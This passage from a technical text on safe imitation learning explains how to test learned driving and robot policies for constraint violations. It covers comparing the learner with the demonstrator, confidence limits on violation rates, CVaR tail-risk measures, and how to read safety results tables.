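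That is a worst case, and the highway experiment found only a small difference. Policies had no crashes whether they were trained with the filter or had it added after training. Those trained with it strayed 26% to 32% further from the human paths than GAIL did, compared with 28% to 34% for those that had it added later. For a machine that rarely triggers its filter, adding it after training may be good enough.

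*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* assumes in its analysis that the demonstrator is always safe, and notes that training with the filter would have a larger advantage if the demonstrator were unsafe. To see why, suppose the driver in the stop-sign example rolls through every sign at 10 km/h. If the filter is added only after training, the cloned policy approaches each line at 10 km/h and the filter brakes hard over the last 0.8 metres. The car is then standing at a stop line, a state that none of the recordings contain, so the policy may fail to set off again.

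DAgger can fill this gap if the filter stays on while the learner collects data. The driver then labels the state where the car is waiting at the line, presumably with "drive on", which is the right action once the car has stopped.

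## Testing whether the trained policy meets the constraint

The training method doesn't settle whether the finished policy is safe, so someone has to run the policy and count violations. The test should use the system exactly as it will operate, including its safety filter if it has one. It has three steps:

1. Apply the constraint cost to the demonstrator's runs and work out how often the demonstrator breaks the rule.
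2. Run the learner from the same starting conditions and work out the same figure.
3. For a sample of the learner's violations, find out whether the demonstrator would have committed them too.

Testing starts with the demonstrator because better imitation brings the learner's violation rate roughly to the demonstrator's. In Cao and Borrelli's racing study, the learner trained by imitation alone had a 15% violation rate, while the demonstrator's was 26%. Someone who tested only that learner might have asked the demonstrator for more labels. Recordings can also make a demonstrator look safer than they are if someone discarded the bad runs before training.

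### Finding out whether the demonstrator would do the same

Suppose the driver always rolls through the same 30 of 100 stop signs, and the learner averages 36 rolls per trip. The difference of six can understate how many violations the learner adds, because the learner may stop at some signs where the driver rolls. To estimate the number added, a tester picks 200 of the learner's rolls at random, restores the simulator to a point well before each stop line, and lets the driver take over. If the driver also rolls in 150 of the 200, about 75% of the learner's violations are copied, or 27 per trip. The learner therefore adds about nine violations and stops at about three signs where the driver rolls. Perfect imitation would remove the nine and bring back the three, for a total of 30. With a budget of 5 violations per trip, this learner needs information about the constraint, because more demonstrations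 from the same driver would not bring it within the budget.

If the driver instead rolls through only three stop signs and the learner rolls through 20, copying the driver at two of them, then DAgger or more recordings could plausibly bring the learner within budget.

The handover has to happen while the driver can still stop the car, or the tester will wrongly count violations caused by late braking as copied from the demonstrations. If an early handover prevents the violation, the tester can repeat the run with later and later handovers to find when the learner's mistake became irreversible.

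*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), which is about AI agents, argues that a reader of a finished transcript can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. This is a reason to run the replay rather than judge from the log alone. For example, a log might show that most of the learner's rolls happened in rain, even though the driver rolls at those junctions in any weather. The paper also describes a common definition of the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone changes the outcome. That definition suits an agent that takes a few dozen large steps. In driving, correcting a tenth of a second of braking would rarely change the outcome, so a full takeover is the better test.

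If the demonstrator acts at random, replaying only the learner's violations is misleading. A driver who rolls through 30% of stop signs will do so in only about 30% of the replays, even if the learner rolls through at almost the same rate and so copied most of its violations from the driver. The tester should also replay the signs where the learner stopped, and compare the learner's rate with the driver's for each type of junction.

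Human drivers are harder to test because nobody can put them back into the same moment on a real road. A tester can show them a recording and ask what they would do, but they may say what the law requires rather than what they usually do. Recordings of their own driving at the same junction are better evidence, if any exist.

### Low imitation loss and high task reward

A learner that has copied the driver's rolls perfectly has a very low loss on new recordings of that driver. A learner can also have a low loss and still fail in ways the demonstrator never did. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a robot arm, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 real runs. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest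 position. The held-out demonstrations could not include this failure because the demonstrator always moved the arm.

Part of that policy's low error came from measuring it over fewer future steps than the others. But two other policies, both measured over the same number of steps, had almost equal errors after 200 demonstrations, and one succeeded in 38% of runs while the other succeeded in 73%. Cowling studied one task in one laboratory and counted task failures, not constraint violations. But the reason for the mismatch also applies to constraint violations, because an added violation often happens in a state that the demonstrator never reached.

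An arm that never moves also never breaks a safety rule, so a violation count needs a measure of task success beside it. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, count an episode as a failure if the policy fails at the task or exceeds the safety budget. They tested policies trained by reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes each. "Lagrangian" marks the ones trained with a multiplier on the constraint cost:

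| Task and policy | Failed the task | Exceeded the budget | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Ant, TRPO Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Car, PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Car, PPO Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Car, TRPO Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

The first policy would look excellent in a table of task results. The last one failed GS and colleagues' acceptance test because the upper confidence limit on its failure rate was 5.1%, above the allowed maximum of 5%.

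### How many runs a test needs

If the true chance of a violation in an episode is p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p = 3% and n = 100, this is just under 5%, so 100 clean episodes are fairly strong evidence against any rate above 3% and weak evidence against lower ones. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general formula, which they derived for small medical trials where no patient is harmed:

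upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. It gives:

| Clean episodes | Highest rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These limits are one-sided. *Physical AI* also gives the two-sided version, under which 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 17%, so it helps to check which version a paper uses. If a single violation occurs, showing a violation rate below 1% takes 473 episodes instead of 299.

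Turning a limit on the share of trips with violations into a limit on J_C also requires a limit on the number of violations per trip. After 100 clean trips, up to 3% of trips could still contain violations. If one of those trips can contain as many as 100 rolls, J_C could be as high as 3, which is within a budget of 5 but 60 times a budget of 0.05.

When the policy does commit violations, the tester has to bound their average number. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for averages, which assumes only that each episode's total lies within a known range. For constraint cost, with N episodes and a range of width b, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

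observed average + b √(ln(20) / 2N)

If a trip can have 0 to 100 rolls, 100 trips give a margin of about 12 rolls, so a learner that averaged 3 could have a true average of 15. Reducing the margin to 2 would take about 3,750 trips. The inequality is very cautious when the range is wide. In *CORE-RL*, the lower limit for one policy with an average reward of 26 was still −274 after 10,000 episodes.

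All these figures depend on episodes being independent and conditions staying constant. Passing the same junction 299 times gives a lot of evidence about that junction but little about others. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about robots that handle unfamiliar objects, for which the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, warn against running trials until enough turn out well, and recommend fixing the number of trials in advance. Testing many versions of a policy causes a similar problem. If 20 versions each have a true violation rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. A designer who uses violation counts to choose among the policies from a DAgger run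 should therefore test the chosen policy again on fresh episodes.

### When conditions change

A confidence limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Vincent and colleagues trained a robot to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when other objects, none of them red, were added, but in 4 of 50 when another red object was in view. In simulation, changing the colour of an object or the background made two policies perform much worse and barely affected three others, and it was hard to see why. Designers can't reliably guess which changes matter, so they have to test them.

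Sensor noise can have a similar effect on violations. In *CORE-RL*, the PPO Lagrangian car exceeded its budget in 3.7% of episodes with perfect sensors and in 18.5% when the researchers added noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range. The ordinary PPO car exceeded its budget less often with noise (14.6% against 19.5%), but possibly only because it was getting less done. Its task failure rate rose from 0% to 70%.

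### What an average hides

Suppose one policy has a constraint cost of 1 on every run, and another has a cost of 20 on 5% of runs and 0 on the rest. Both have J_C = 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) tells them apart by averaging only the worst share of runs. For the worst 5%, it is 1 for the first policy and 20 for the second. For the worst 10%, it is 1 and 10, because half of the second policy's worst tenth consists of runs with no cost. The formula for a worst share q is

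CVaR_q(Z) = min_ν { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / q }

where Z is the total cost of a run and ν is a threshold.

Some papers instead define CVaR as the average over all runs at or above the threshold for the worst share. This gives the wrong value when many runs tie at the threshold, which is common with violation counts. For the second policy and the worst 10%, the threshold is 0, so the average includes every run and comes to 1.

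CVaR separates the three drivers from the first section, who all have J_C = 5. For the worst 5% of trips, it is about 10 for the driver who rolls at random, 100 for the one who occasionally ignores every sign, and 5 for the one who always rolls through the same five signs. CVaR therefore ranks the last driver as the safest, although one of those signs is outside a school. It measures how violations are spread over runs, but not which ones are dangerous, so a tester also needs a list of violations by type. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends describing each kind of failure and how often it occurred.

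Measuring a policy's worst outcomes takes many runs. The worst 5% of 100 runs is only five runs, and a tester who does 50 runs has an 8% chance of missing a disaster that occurs in 5% of runs.

### Risk measured against the demonstrator

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL: Risk-Averse Imitation Learning*, asked whether GAIL's average performance hides a bad tail. Using the original GAIL tasks and demonstrators, they found that GAIL's learners had heavier tails of high-cost runs than the demonstrators on most tasks. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning, adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective:

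min_{π,ν} max_D { E_π[log D] + E_{π_D}[log(1 − D)] − H(π) + λ_CVaR ( ν + E_π[max(Z_D − ν, 0)] / 0.1 ) }

Z_D is the total cost that the discriminator assigns to a run, and λ_CVaR is a weight, set between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the task. The learner therefore tries to improve the 10% of its runs that the discriminator rates worst, as well as the average run. These are the average task rewards over the worst 10% of runs, so higher is better:

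| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | Risk-averse imitation learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's tail was worse than the demonstrator's on four tasks and better on Walker. The new method's tail was better than GAIL's on all five tasks. However, each figure comes from 50 runs, so it depends on about five bad runs.

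The finding about GAIL was also hard to reproduce. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor tails. They were not very surprised, because these simulators are deterministic and runs differ only because of the policy's own randomness. They also think one of the gradients in the 2017 paper is wrong, and they corrected it when they ran that paper's method.

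In theory, the worst runs are still a concern. Lacotte and colleagues proved that when the learner's and demonstrator's occupancy measures are a Wasserstein distance δ apart, their CVaRs over the worst fraction q of runs can differ by δ/q or more. (The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the mismatched states and actions are.) For the worst 5% of runs, the gap in risk can be 20 times the distance between the occupancy measures.

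Their own method, risk-sensitive GAIL, aims to minimise the expected cost subject to

CVaR_q(learner) ≤ CVaR_q(demonstrator)

Since the demonstrator's cost function is unknown, the discriminator again substitutes for it. Risk-averse imitation learning compares the learner's tail cost with the demonstrator's average cost, whereas risk-sensitive GAIL compares the tail costs of both. The researchers added noise to four tasks and trained each method with ten seeds. On Walker, the average reward over the worst 30% of runs was 5,341 for GAIL, 6,012 for risk-averse imitation learning and 6,111 for risk-sensitive GAIL. The difference between the last two is too small to show which is better, and risk-sensitive GAIL was clearly ahead on this measure only on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. A second set of results favours it more strongly, but these are averages over the ten best of the last 100 policies,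 picked separately for each measure, which inflates the scores of any method whose results vary.

Both methods measure risk by the demonstrator's cost, not by an independent safety rule, which can make the stop-sign problem worse. When the learner rolls through 5% of signs and the driver rolls through 30%, the discriminator from the GAIL section assigns a roll a cost 1.4 lower than a stop, so the runs with the fewest rolls have the highest cost. A term that penalises the highest-cost runs would then penalise the safest trips most. Even with the true constraint cost in place of the discriminator's, the limit in risk-sensitive GAIL would be the driver's own tail, about 38 rolls on the worst 10% of trips. A designer who wants the policy to follow the rule should calculate CVaR from C and choose the limit independently of the demonstrator.

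### Reading a results table

The source of the cost labels is the most useful thing to know about a safety result. A simulator can count every violation exactly, but a person may miss some, and a learned cost function may have mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit. If training used a learned cost, the test should use a different source of labels. The measured cost also depends on whether a run ends at its first violation. If a simulator stopped each trip at the first roll, the driver with 30 rolls per trip would have a measured J_C of about 1.

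The cost budget used in testing may differ from the one used in training. GS and colleagues trained their Lagrangian policies with a cost limit of 25 and tested them with a limit of 100. Their PPO Lagrangian policy still exceeded 100 in 80% of episodes on the ant task. Some papers use the demonstrator's own cost as the budget, so staying within it only means that the policy's cost is no higher than the demonstrator's.

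Training with several seeds shows whether a result comes from the method or from one lucky policy. Cao and Borrelli trained six policies with a fixed penalty of weight 10, and these had violations in 8, 25, 12, 73, 18 and 13 of 120 episodes. The average rate is 21%, but the individual rates range from 7% to 61%. Because the 720 episodes come from only six policies, they are little help in predicting how a seventh would behave. *CORE-RL* tests each policy for 10,000 episodes but trains each method with only one seed. This is the right design for deciding whether to accept a particular policy, but a poor one for choosing a training method.

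Most tables include results only for the finished policy. In the tests that Cao and Borrelli ran during training, nearly every episode before epoch 90 of 300 broke the constraint, even for the method whose final violation rate was 1%. This does no harm in a simulator, but anyone who plans to train on a real machine needs to know how many violations occurred throughout training, and over how many episodes.
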